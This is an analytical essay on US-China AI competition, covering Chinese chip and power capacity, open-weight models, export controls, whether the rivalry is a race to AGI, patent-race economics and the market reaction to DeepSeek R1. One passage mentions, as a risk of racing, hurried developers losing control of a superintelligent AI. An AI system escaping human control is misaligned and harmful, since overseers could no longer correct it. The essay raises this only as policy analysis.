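China has built generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States since 2020, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none. But extra electricity adds computing power only if there are chips to use it, and China's AI chips need very little of the country's electricity.

The Institute for Progress estimates that China has AI computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100 chips, including smuggled chips and those rented abroad. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so the total is about 6.4 gigawatts. Even if every chip needed three times as much electricity for the same work, the total would be about 19 gigawatts, or 1% of the generating capacity that China has added since 2020. Much of that capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum,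 but it would still supply much more electricity than the chips need.

Cheap power helps a country with inferior chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them into one system, which uses more electricity than a smaller number of Nvidia chips doing the same job. But the benefit is limited. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They found room for up to 286 megawatts of AI equipment but only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Electricity would become a much bigger Chinese advantage if the chip shortage ended.

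### Why Chinese companies give their models away

A developer that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers can still reach them by publishing its model's weights. Amazon now offers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through its cloud service, and Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1, so American data centres run the models. Publishing the weights also lets outside programmers improve the model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, with the largest gains among small models.

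Open weights can also reduce distrust. A European bank may not want to send its customers' records to a company in Hangzhou, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. Neither government can then cut the bank off from the model, the way foreign users of Fable 5 were cut off in June. The bank must still worry about hidden flaws in the model.

A Chinese developer gives up relatively little income by publishing, because price competition keeps the income from closed access low at home. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, cites developers' price lists that put a million output tokens at $3.96 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If a company sold only output tokens at these prices, revenue of $1 billion would require

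- $1 billion ÷ $20 per million = 50 trillion tokens for Anthropic
- $1 billion ÷ $3.96 per million = about 253 trillion tokens for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek must therefore generate five times as much text as Anthropic, with fewer chips, to earn the same revenue. The gap is wider for profit. Rhodium estimates gross margins of 65% for Anthropic and 45% for DeepSeek. At those margins, Anthropic must generate about 77 trillion tokens to earn $1 billion in gross profit, and DeepSeek must generate about 561 trillion.

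The DeepSeek price is uncertain because the Hindustan Times reported a different figure for V4 in June, $0.87 per million tokens. DeepSeek may have raised its price, or the two figures may apply to different terms of sale. At $0.87, earning $1 billion in revenue would require selling about 1,150 trillion tokens.

Chinese companies' AI models are heavily used. ByteDance's Doubao processes 180 trillion tokens a day, which would bring in $1 billion in less than a day and a half at DeepSeek's higher price. But ByteDance's annual recurring revenue from AI is only about $4 billion. Many of those tokens are inputs, which cost less, and much of the use is free.

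Beijing supports open models partly because they reduce China's dependence on foreign technology that Washington could restrict. Its AI Plus plan calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models take less compute to deploy, so Chinese factories can use them to generate valuable industrial data even without the best chips.

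### Did the controls cause the turn to open models?

Jin and colleagues studied whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in order to use or change it. The researchers looked at five weeks around each of four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidises chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each group of projects *g* and each week *t*, they calculated

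Δ(*g*, *t*) = average forks in week *t* − average forks in the week before the event.

After the events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project among developers classed as Chinese, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The researchers also compared these changes with those for other kinds of software, to allow for a general increase in Chinese programming. Separately, they found that Chinese researchers published relatively more on efficient models after October 2022.

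Jin and colleagues show that open-model activity rose around the time of the controls, and they claim only an association. They had no direct record of where each developer lived, so they inferred it from the time of day, assigning forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If these hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" period includes the European working day and the American morning. It is also three times as long as the American period, so a worldwide increase would appear mainly in the Chinese figures, though that alone would not produce a twelve-fold difference.

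The timing also makes the results harder to interpret. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, so an apparent reaction to the controls could be programmers copying a popular new model. The comparison week for October 2022 probably overlapped with China's National Day holiday, when fewer people were working. Comparing with other software should remove some of the holiday effect but not the effect of a new language model.

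China was also promoting open-source software years before the controls, and its developers had commercial reasons to publish. The controls probably strengthened an existing tendency, but the study cannot show by how much.

### How American companies and officials respond

Cheap Chinese models put some pressure on American prices, mostly for routine work. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, for customers that process large volumes. It was also competing with Google and Anthropic, so it is unclear how much of the pressure came from Chinese models. At the top of the market, Anthropic still charges several times DeepSeek's price and keeps a 65% gross margin, which it could hardly do if its customers saw the two companies' models as interchangeable.

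Another response is to publish more American open models. Nvidia and other companies argued in 2026 that American leadership depends partly on widely adopted open models, and the Energy Department has started an initiative to provide them for science. Nvidia stands to benefit, because open models give more companies a reason to buy chips. American companies also use Chinese models in their research. Jin and colleagues found frequent mentions of Chinese models in papers by researchers at American firms but almost none in US patents, perhaps because lawyers prefer not to draw attention to the models.

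Developers of closed models have more to gain from restrictions. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and American developers now share information to detect it. Their stated reason is national security, but these measures would also weaken cheaper competitors.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their systems and stop buying them. It cited risks to data and the supply chain, according to Global Times's description of an Energy Department notice dated 27 October. The order leaves private companies free to use DeepSeek, so it can have little direct effect on American developers' prices. There is no good evidence that American AI companies asked for the order.

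The second premise therefore holds more clearly for American influence on China than for the reverse. American chip controls have given Chinese companies strong reasons to save computing power, rent it abroad and support Huawei. Chinese models have prompted American restrictions and more interest in open weights. There is much weaker evidence that they make American developers release models sooner, and the fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 does not show that they do.

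### Whether the controls are worthwhile

Supporters of the controls can cite evidence that they work where governments enforce them. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Huawei cannot replace the missing chips soon. American companies also lose less business than one might expect, since Amazon alone has more demand for computing than it can meet and would use chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China. Some supporters want a longer lead so that American developers could slow down without falling behind.

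Opponents argue that the controls give up a large market and encourage China to build a rival industry. Huang says that selling Nvidia chips in China would keep developers there dependent on American technology, though his company would also earn the revenue. His argument is weakened by Beijing already pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei. The shortage of memory also limits how far extra money could speed up Chinese chip production. A better objection is that the controls do little about AI already in use, because a factory can run a published model on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it.

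The Institute for Progress counts about 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents as rented abroad. By a rough estimate from the compute-gap formula, losing all of them would put China's models only about one more month behind if training shrank in proportion. If rented chips do half of China's training, losing them would add about three months. Gaining 900,000 H200s would shorten the lag by less than a month. These estimates cover a single year, and a continuing shortage would increase the delay as American capacity grows. By the same formula, stopping distillation could add up to six and a half months to the lag, but chip rules cannot stop it because copying a model's answers requires only an account with its developer.

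## Whether the two countries are in a race

Delaying Chinese models by a few months matters a great deal if the United States and China are racing, and much less if they are not. American officials usually assume that they are. The host of Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". He then asked two specialists whether a race was the right way to think about the competition, and both said no. Part of the disagreement is about what "race" means.

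### Four kinds of contest

A race is a contest in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving second, and each side knows it. Call the value of arriving first *F* and the value of arriving second *S*. If extra effort raises a competitor's chance of coming first by Δ*p*, the rivalry makes that effort worth an additional

Δ*p* × (*F* − *S*).

Suppose first place is worth $3 trillion and an effort raises the chance of winning it by 10 percentage points. If second place is worth $2.7 trillion, the effort has an expected value of $30 billion. If second place is worth only $300 billion, the effort's expected value is $270 billion. A company may also want its revenue sooner, but it would want that even without a rival.

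Three other contests are easy to confuse with a race.

| | What brings the reward | What ends the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Arriving first | Somebody arrives |
| Arms race | Being stronger than the rival, or at least no weaker | An agreement, exhaustion or war |
| Market competition | Selling at a profit | Nothing, though companies may drop out |
| Standards contest | Having the most users and compatible products | One standard becomes too costly to abandon |

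In an arms race, each side's weapons make the other less safe, so both may keep building and end up poorer but no safer. In a market, several sellers can do well at once. In a standards contest, a late but cheap product that enough people build on can beat an earlier, better one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, though military AI could produce one. Many prefer the term "technology race". One study describes a race that combines the fears of an arms race with the rewards of a patent race, in which the first inventor gets the monopoly. Another compares AI to the space race, where much of the prize was prestige.

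### Three cases

There could be a real race to build the first AI system that can do the work of AI researchers, because its owner could use it to build the next system faster. The case for a race depends heavily on how much faster, which nobody knows. Suppose the leader builds such a system six months before the follower, and its research then runs *k* times as fast as before. When the follower builds its own, the leader has made 6*k* months of progress at the old pace. If shortages of chips keep *k* close to 1, second place is nearly as good as first. If *k* is 2, the leader has made a year's worth of progress, which the follower might survive. If *k* is 10, the leader has made five years' worth.

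Industrial robots are an ordinary market. If a Chinese company releases a good welding robot in March and an American company releases one in September, factories can still buy the American robot. Companies in both countries can also share the rewards. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while American firms such as Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind make some of the best models for controlling robots, as Chan told Congress. An early start helps because large-scale production lowers costs, but it does not shut others out. Beijing's ambitions go beyond selling machines, though wanting to dominate a market does not make it a race. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that Beijing believes true AI dominance will come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world.

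A software developer in Kenya who chooses between a Chinese and an American model is taking part in a standards contest, though a weak one. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* counts more than 180,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, each of which gives somebody a reason to stay with Qwen. But Graylin also notes that the most popular model on Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025, so many users switch easily.

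Choosing a national supplier of chips and data centres is harder to undo. David Edelman, a former White House official and one of the two Brookings guests, compared it with 5G mobile networks, which the United States built widely even though its security officials despaired at depending on foreign hardware. Washington would like other countries to choose one side's technology, but many have long dealt with both powers and will try to continue, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025).

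David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has defined winning the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That describes a contest over whose technology becomes the standard, which fits poorly with his warning that every month counts. A developer in Kenya, for example, is more likely to care about price and reliability than about which country had the best model in a given month.

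### A finish line

The two countries are said to be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable. This claim assumes that there is a finish line, that reaching it first gives a lasting advantage, that both governments believe this, and that both act on it.

The best reason to expect a finish line is the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are only opinions, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how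 quickly factories or medical trials can change.

Edelman doubts that anybody would notice the moment AGI arrived. He said it will not arrive all at once, and that one could argue some form of it already exists. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that there is no single finish line. He sees competition in several fields at once: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the world's technologies and standards, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons. Because leading in one field does not guarantee leading in the others, he expects each country to lead in some of them, which he calls an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity.

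Kahl describes the present well, but his argument is weaker against the claim about superintelligence. If a superhuman model could design better chips and robots, a lead in models would carry over into the other fields he discusses. Edelman's objection that there is no visible finish line is similarly limited, because a race needs only a stretch of progress where being slightly ahead becomes far more valuable. An invisible finish line might make matters worse, because neither side would know when it could safely stop.

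### A lasting advantage

An early lead in AI could in principle bring military dominance. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence reliable enough to stop the enemy's nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. The United States also has the means to extend a lead. Kahl estimates that it has roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. Dan Wang also estimates a sevenfold American advantage.

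Sceptics usually answer that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. Soviet spies helped to end it. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded that AI rivals would stay close behind even if laboratories were as secure as Los Alamos. According to a Lowy Institute essay, Chinese laboratories would follow any American superintelligence closely, and the United States could not count on keeping a monopoly unless its advantage were decisive at once.

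The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. This shows that rivals can copy a technology, but not that a four-year lead in AI would be too short to matter. If AI made research ten times faster, four years would bring as much progress as forty years at the old pace. Chinese developers also learn from American models by using them, which they couldn't do if an American company kept its best system to itself.

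Slow adoption by armed forces is a more reliable limit on the value of a lead. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, says that approving a model for classified American military work can take over 12 months. He cites reports that the United States planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A six-month lead in the laboratory is of little military use if the armed forces need a year to approve the model. The premise is therefore possible but unproven, and it requires both a very large acceleration in research and a way to use the results quickly.

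### What the two governments believe

The Biden administration came closest to accepting the whole argument. Some of its officials thought that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such ideas had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy, which still aimed mainly to keep a general technological lead over China.

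Donald Trump speaks of winning more often than his predecessor did. The first line of his administration's AI plan describes a race for global dominance, and in September 2026 he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Politicians of both parties talk this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, on the need to beat China. But some of the officials who talk about a race evidently do not believe that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called that idea a harmful distraction.

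There is less evidence about what Beijing believes, and most of it suggests that AGI is not its focus. Kyle Chan, the other Brookings guest, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its policymakers take AI very seriously but see it as a way to improve the rest of the economy. He told Congress that China is running several other races, to make models more efficient, to get people to use them, and to build AI into physical products. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

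Other evidence suggests that China is racing. Its latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will explore ways to develop general AI, though Transformer calls the wording cautious and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" than to Silicon Valley's AGI. The leaders of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all named AGI as a goal. Beijing also treats its AI experts as a national asset, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese economic and political thinking than in American policy, where it serves more to justify decisions after the fact.

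The views of Chinese companies matter even if their government does not share them. A Chinese laboratory could reach AGI months after an American one without any order from Beijing, and the state could then take control of the result. American officials who worry about being overtaken therefore have some reason to discount reassuring Chinese policy papers. Chan himself spoke differently five weeks after the June discussion, by which time Moonshot had released Kimi K3. He said in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that the contest between the countries was arguably a bigger race than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

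### What the two governments do

Neither government consistently acts as though a race were about to end. The United States has restricted China's access to chips, as a country in a race would, but it has also approved sales of Nvidia's H200. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) gives an earlier example from 2025, when the administration annoyed security experts by letting Nvidia resume selling its weaker H20 chip to China.

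Beijing made a similar choice when it told its AI companies to hold off buying Nvidia's chips. A government that expected AGI within two years would probably have let them buy every chip they could get. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power for one large project, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Such a project would be hard to hide completely, since researchers already use satellite images to estimate the capacity of Chinese data centres.

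Both decisions are compatible with a longer race. A country that expects the race to end in fifteen years has good reason to build its own chip industry first, even if this slows its AI companies now. Chan compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the American controls. The evidence against a sprint to AGI is therefore much stronger than the evidence against a long contest for technological independence.

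Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. They found no sign of a major Chinese investment in a project like the Manhattan Project. An article in Transformer supports this view by comparing funding: Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The comparison is less informative now because private investors have since put far more money into Chinese start-ups, although private investment is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

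### Who promotes the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of them benefit from it through investments, government contracts or lighter regulation.

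The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, gives the history. American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up, according to the *New Yorker*. One official later decided that Altman's claim about China was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing claimed it would let China take the lead.

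Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* finds that people with industry motives have been the main users of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s, and that they use it to argue against regulation. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, give more weight to officials and policy experts who treat AI as a matter of national security. Both explanations can be true, since corporate lobbying works better on officials who are already worried.

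Companies also use the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about selling chips to China, yet each presents its own position as the way for America to win, so appealing to the race cannot settle which one is right.

However, a claim can be true even if somebody profits from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's best evidence is about what the Chinese government has said and done, and it would be just as strong if no American company had lobbied. The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

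### Whether belief in a race can start one

The United States could start a race by mistakenly believing that China is already racing. American officials would speed up their own development and try to slow China's. Chinese officials would conclude from these actions that the United States wants permanent dominance, and would start a crash programme. The Americans would then discover the programme and take it as proof that China had been racing all along.

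Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but could feel compelled to start. They see three dangers in such a race. The United States might lose it. The race might cause a war, either because both sides could overestimate their strength, since AI is harder to count than missiles, or because one side might attack before the other gained a decisive advantage. Hurried developers might lose control of an AI system much more intelligent than people, in which case neither country would win.

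Rendall and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the second danger. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and few would risk nuclear war over something they did not believe in. The same disbelief would make a Chinese crash programme less likely. Both dangers would therefore grow if American officials convinced their Chinese counterparts that superintelligence is real and close.

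A forum post, *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, applies this reasoning to American strategy. An attempt to build decisive AI that looks like a good bet on its own may be a bad one once rivals react. Supporters of racing therefore have to show that the attempt would be the United States' best option even if it provoked China to try harder.

The American half of the process is easier to document. After years of warnings about China, the Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The best example on the Chinese side is chips. Chan told Congress that American controls sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole supply chain. But China had set ambitious goals for the industry in 2014, so the controls accelerated an existing effort. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI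 Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses make each other harsher.

Some evidence suggests that the competition also hinders work on AI safety. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the new American AI plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one remark, but the speaker is closer to the Chinese debate than most American commentators are. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, says the competition has held back an international framework for safe AI.

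To show that American belief had created a race to AGI, one would first need to find a clear change in Chinese conduct. For example, the government might gather chips for a single project, buy from Nvidia even at Huawei's expense, or order its best laboratories to stop publishing their models' weights. One would then need to show that American words or actions caused the change. This is harder, because a powerful new model could alarm both governments at once, and each might speed up for its own reasons. Internal documents that cited American intentions would be good evidence, as would a change that came soon after an American policy announcement, when there was no major technical news.

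So far, China's chip programme partly meets this standard and its work on AGI does not. The line about general AI in the Five-Year Plan might be an early sign of a change, but a simpler explanation is that China published its previous plan in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Any government writing a new one in 2026 would have had more to say about general AI.

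## How much the rivalry adds to the pace of development

The United States and China could push each other to develop AI faster even if neither is racing towards AGI. "Faster" can mean that the best models improve more quickly, or that people and companies adopt AI more quickly. A price cut, for example, may greatly increase use without improving the best model.

Measuring how much the rivalry adds would require comparing each country's actual pace with its pace if the other had no AI industry. Nobody can observe that alternative, and it is hard even to imagine because the two industries share people and ideas. According to Qian, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. A fair comparison for the United States would keep those researchers in their American jobs and remove only the Chinese companies. For China, the comparison would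 remove the American models that Chinese developers learn from, but also Washington's reason for withholding chips.

### Patent races

Economists have long studied contests in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first gets the reward. In the version by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm spends an amount *x* at the start, which buys it a rate of success *h*(*x*). With *n* identical firms, the average wait for the invention is

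1 / (*n* × *h*(*x*)).

When firms racing to invent something must commit their spending in advance, an additional firm lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so each firm spends less. The combined rate of success still rises, and the invention arrives earlier. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) instead gives firms running costs that stop when somebody wins, and an additional rival then makes each firm spend more. AI developers face both kinds of cost, since they must commit to data centres in advance but pay salaries and rent computers month by month.

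Suppose three American developers each achieve breakthroughs at a rate of 0.5 a year, so together they average one every eight months. A weaker Chinese developer then enters with a rate of 0.25 a year.

| How each American developer responds | Average wait for a breakthrough anywhere | Average wait for an American breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No change (rate stays at 0.5) | 6.9 months | 8.0 months |
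| Spends less (rate falls to 0.45) | 7.5 months | 8.9 months |
| Spends more (rate rises to 0.55) | 6.3 months | 7.3 months |

The breakthrough comes sooner in every row, but the American developers may become faster or slower. The gain is modest because the field already had three strong competitors. By contrast, a single developer with a rate of 0.5 breakthroughs per year would take two years on average, and adding an equal rival would cut the average wait to one year.

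These models exaggerate the pressure in one respect, because an AI developer that arrives six months late can still sell its product. Loury found that firms in such a contest together spend more than is best for society, partly because they duplicate one another's work.

### Close rivals and distant ones

The distance between competitors matters as well as their number. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, modelled industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart. Tougher competition cuts the profits of level firms, so each tries harder to get ahead and escape it. A firm that is behind earns little anyway. For that firm, competition mainly reduces the reward for catching up, so it tries less hard. The two firms' research efforts are

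- level firm: *n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*
- follower: *n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2π) − *h* − *n*₀

where π is the leader's profit, *h* is the ease of copying the leader, and Δ is the strength of competition, from ½ to 1. If π is 0.5 and *h* is 0.1, moving from the weakest competition to the strongest raises a level firm's effort by 47% and lowers a follower's by 25%.

As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, in an inverted U. More competition raises innovation when competition is weak, because most industries then have evenly matched firms. Once competition is intense, most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition lowers innovation. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition. Innovation peaked where margins were about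 5%. To check that competition was the cause, they used events such as privatisations and the creation of the European single market, which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation.

China is about six months behind the United States, and whether that makes it a close rival depends on what counts as one step of progress. If a step is a new generation of models, which takes a year, the two countries are nearly level and should spur each other on. If a step is a new release, which comes every two or three months, Chinese developers are two or three steps behind, and the pressure may discourage them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close rivals by either measure because they keep overtaking one another.

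The theory only partly fits AI. In the model, a leader stops innovating once it is a step ahead, because the follower will copy its previous step anyway. Distillation allows similar copying, but American developers have kept innovating, probably because they still have to beat one another. AI's position on the curve is also unknown, because the British study measured competition by operating profits, and its scale does not cover developers that lose money.

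Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) reviewed the later research in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. They concluded that the inverted U has held up "reasonably well", though Griffith co-wrote the original study. They also found that competition increases innovation more often than it reduces it.

European companies that faced more competition from Chinese imports took out more patents. But *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that American companies exposed to Chinese imports cut their research spending and produced fewer patents, with a larger effect on the less profitable ones. One explanation is that American markets were already more competitive than European ones, so the extra pressure did more harm than good. American AI is also very competitive already, so Chinese competition could have a similar effect there.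 The comparison is loose, though, because many of those imports were cheap versions of established products, unlike the best Chinese AI models.

Other studies in the review suggest that the first few competitors matter most. Hard disk makers innovated more as the industry grew from one company to two and from two to three, but the benefit of a fourth was unclear. A study of computer processors estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more without its rival AMD. The United States already has three leading AI developers, so the research gives little reason to expect competition from China to add much.

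### Government help justified by China

The rivalry may speed up AI development more through governments than through markets. *Axios* journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recalled that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. The Trump administration's AI plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

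Companies and their supporters use the same argument to ask for particular favours. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI has opposed limits on training with copyrighted material by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy co-founded by a former national security adviser to Trump, cites China to argue for faster permits for power plants and data centres, lighter antitrust enforcement and broad access to training data.

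Faster permits could matter a great deal, because developers cannot use chips until they have a building and electricity for them. So far, those who cite competition with China to argue for faster permits have gotten less than they want. American Global Strategies, which makes this argument, complains that Congress has only "tinkered at the margins" of permitting and that projects still wait for years. Lighter regulation can save only the time that compliance would have taken, and the United States had few binding rules on frontier models to remove.

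Direct public funding in the United States is small compared with private spending. The Defense Department's $1.8 billion request for AI in 2024 was less than 1% of four technology companies' capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Congress has not funded the AGI programme that its commission on China recommended in 2024. In China, where the state supplies about a quarter of direct investment in AI, public money could have a much larger effect, especially on chips.

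### What the rivalry takes away

Competition between the two countries also slows AI development. American chip controls are the clearest case, since they leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise buy. If American AI companies buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China, the controls may speed up development in the United States.

China can restrict supplies too. In October 2025 it announced controls on products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Froman warned that enforcing them could disrupt the supply chain for advanced computing. The following month, Beijing suspended the new rules for a year, so they illustrate only a potential harm from the rivalry.

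Restrictions on people could do more damage to the United States than to China. American Global Strategies says that the world's best AI researchers find it difficult to study, work and stay in the country. Qian reports, however, that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments.

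The two industries also repeat each other's work. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so developers in both countries start training on largely the same material, most of it Western. Each closed laboratory must discover for itself what the others already know. Chinese developers reduce this duplication when they publish their methods and weights.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

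On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. On tests of mathematics and science, it roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. A million output tokens from R1 cost $2.19, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek later said the computing for R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of nearly $6 million for the underlying model. Public attention peaked a week after the release, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026).

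After DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices at that time with those around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 eighteen months later.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
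| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | not listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia's fall does not prove that DeepSeek intensified the race, though people often cite it as proof. Investors sold the shares because they expected developers to need fewer chips and spend less. Shares in Meta, which buys chips, rose slightly. The investors were wrong about demand. Taboga finds that orders for AI chips did not decline, and that people used more Chinese and open-weight models as well as more closed ones.

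American companies did not cut their spending after DeepSeek's success, but much of it was already planned. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years, on 21 January. On 24 January, three days before the crash, Meta said it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. Alphabet and Amazon followed in early February with about $75 billion and $100 billion. Those two could have adjusted their figures, but companies arrange land, power and chips on this scale many months ahead. Meta and Alphabet raised their plans later in the year, which could be explained by fear of China or by growing demand from customers.

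The most direct evidence that DeepSeek hurried an American developer comes from Sam Altman. On 27 January he called R1 impressive, said a new competitor was invigorating, and promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later, but that was on schedule, since it had said in December that it planned to launch the model around the end of January. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) nevertheless describes the release as a response to DeepSeek.

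DeepSeek had a clearer influence on how companies sold their models. The same analysis reports that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in the preceding days, and Taboga says American laboratories responded partly by publishing open-weight models of their own. Both changes help AI spread, but they do not show that the next frontier model arrived sooner.

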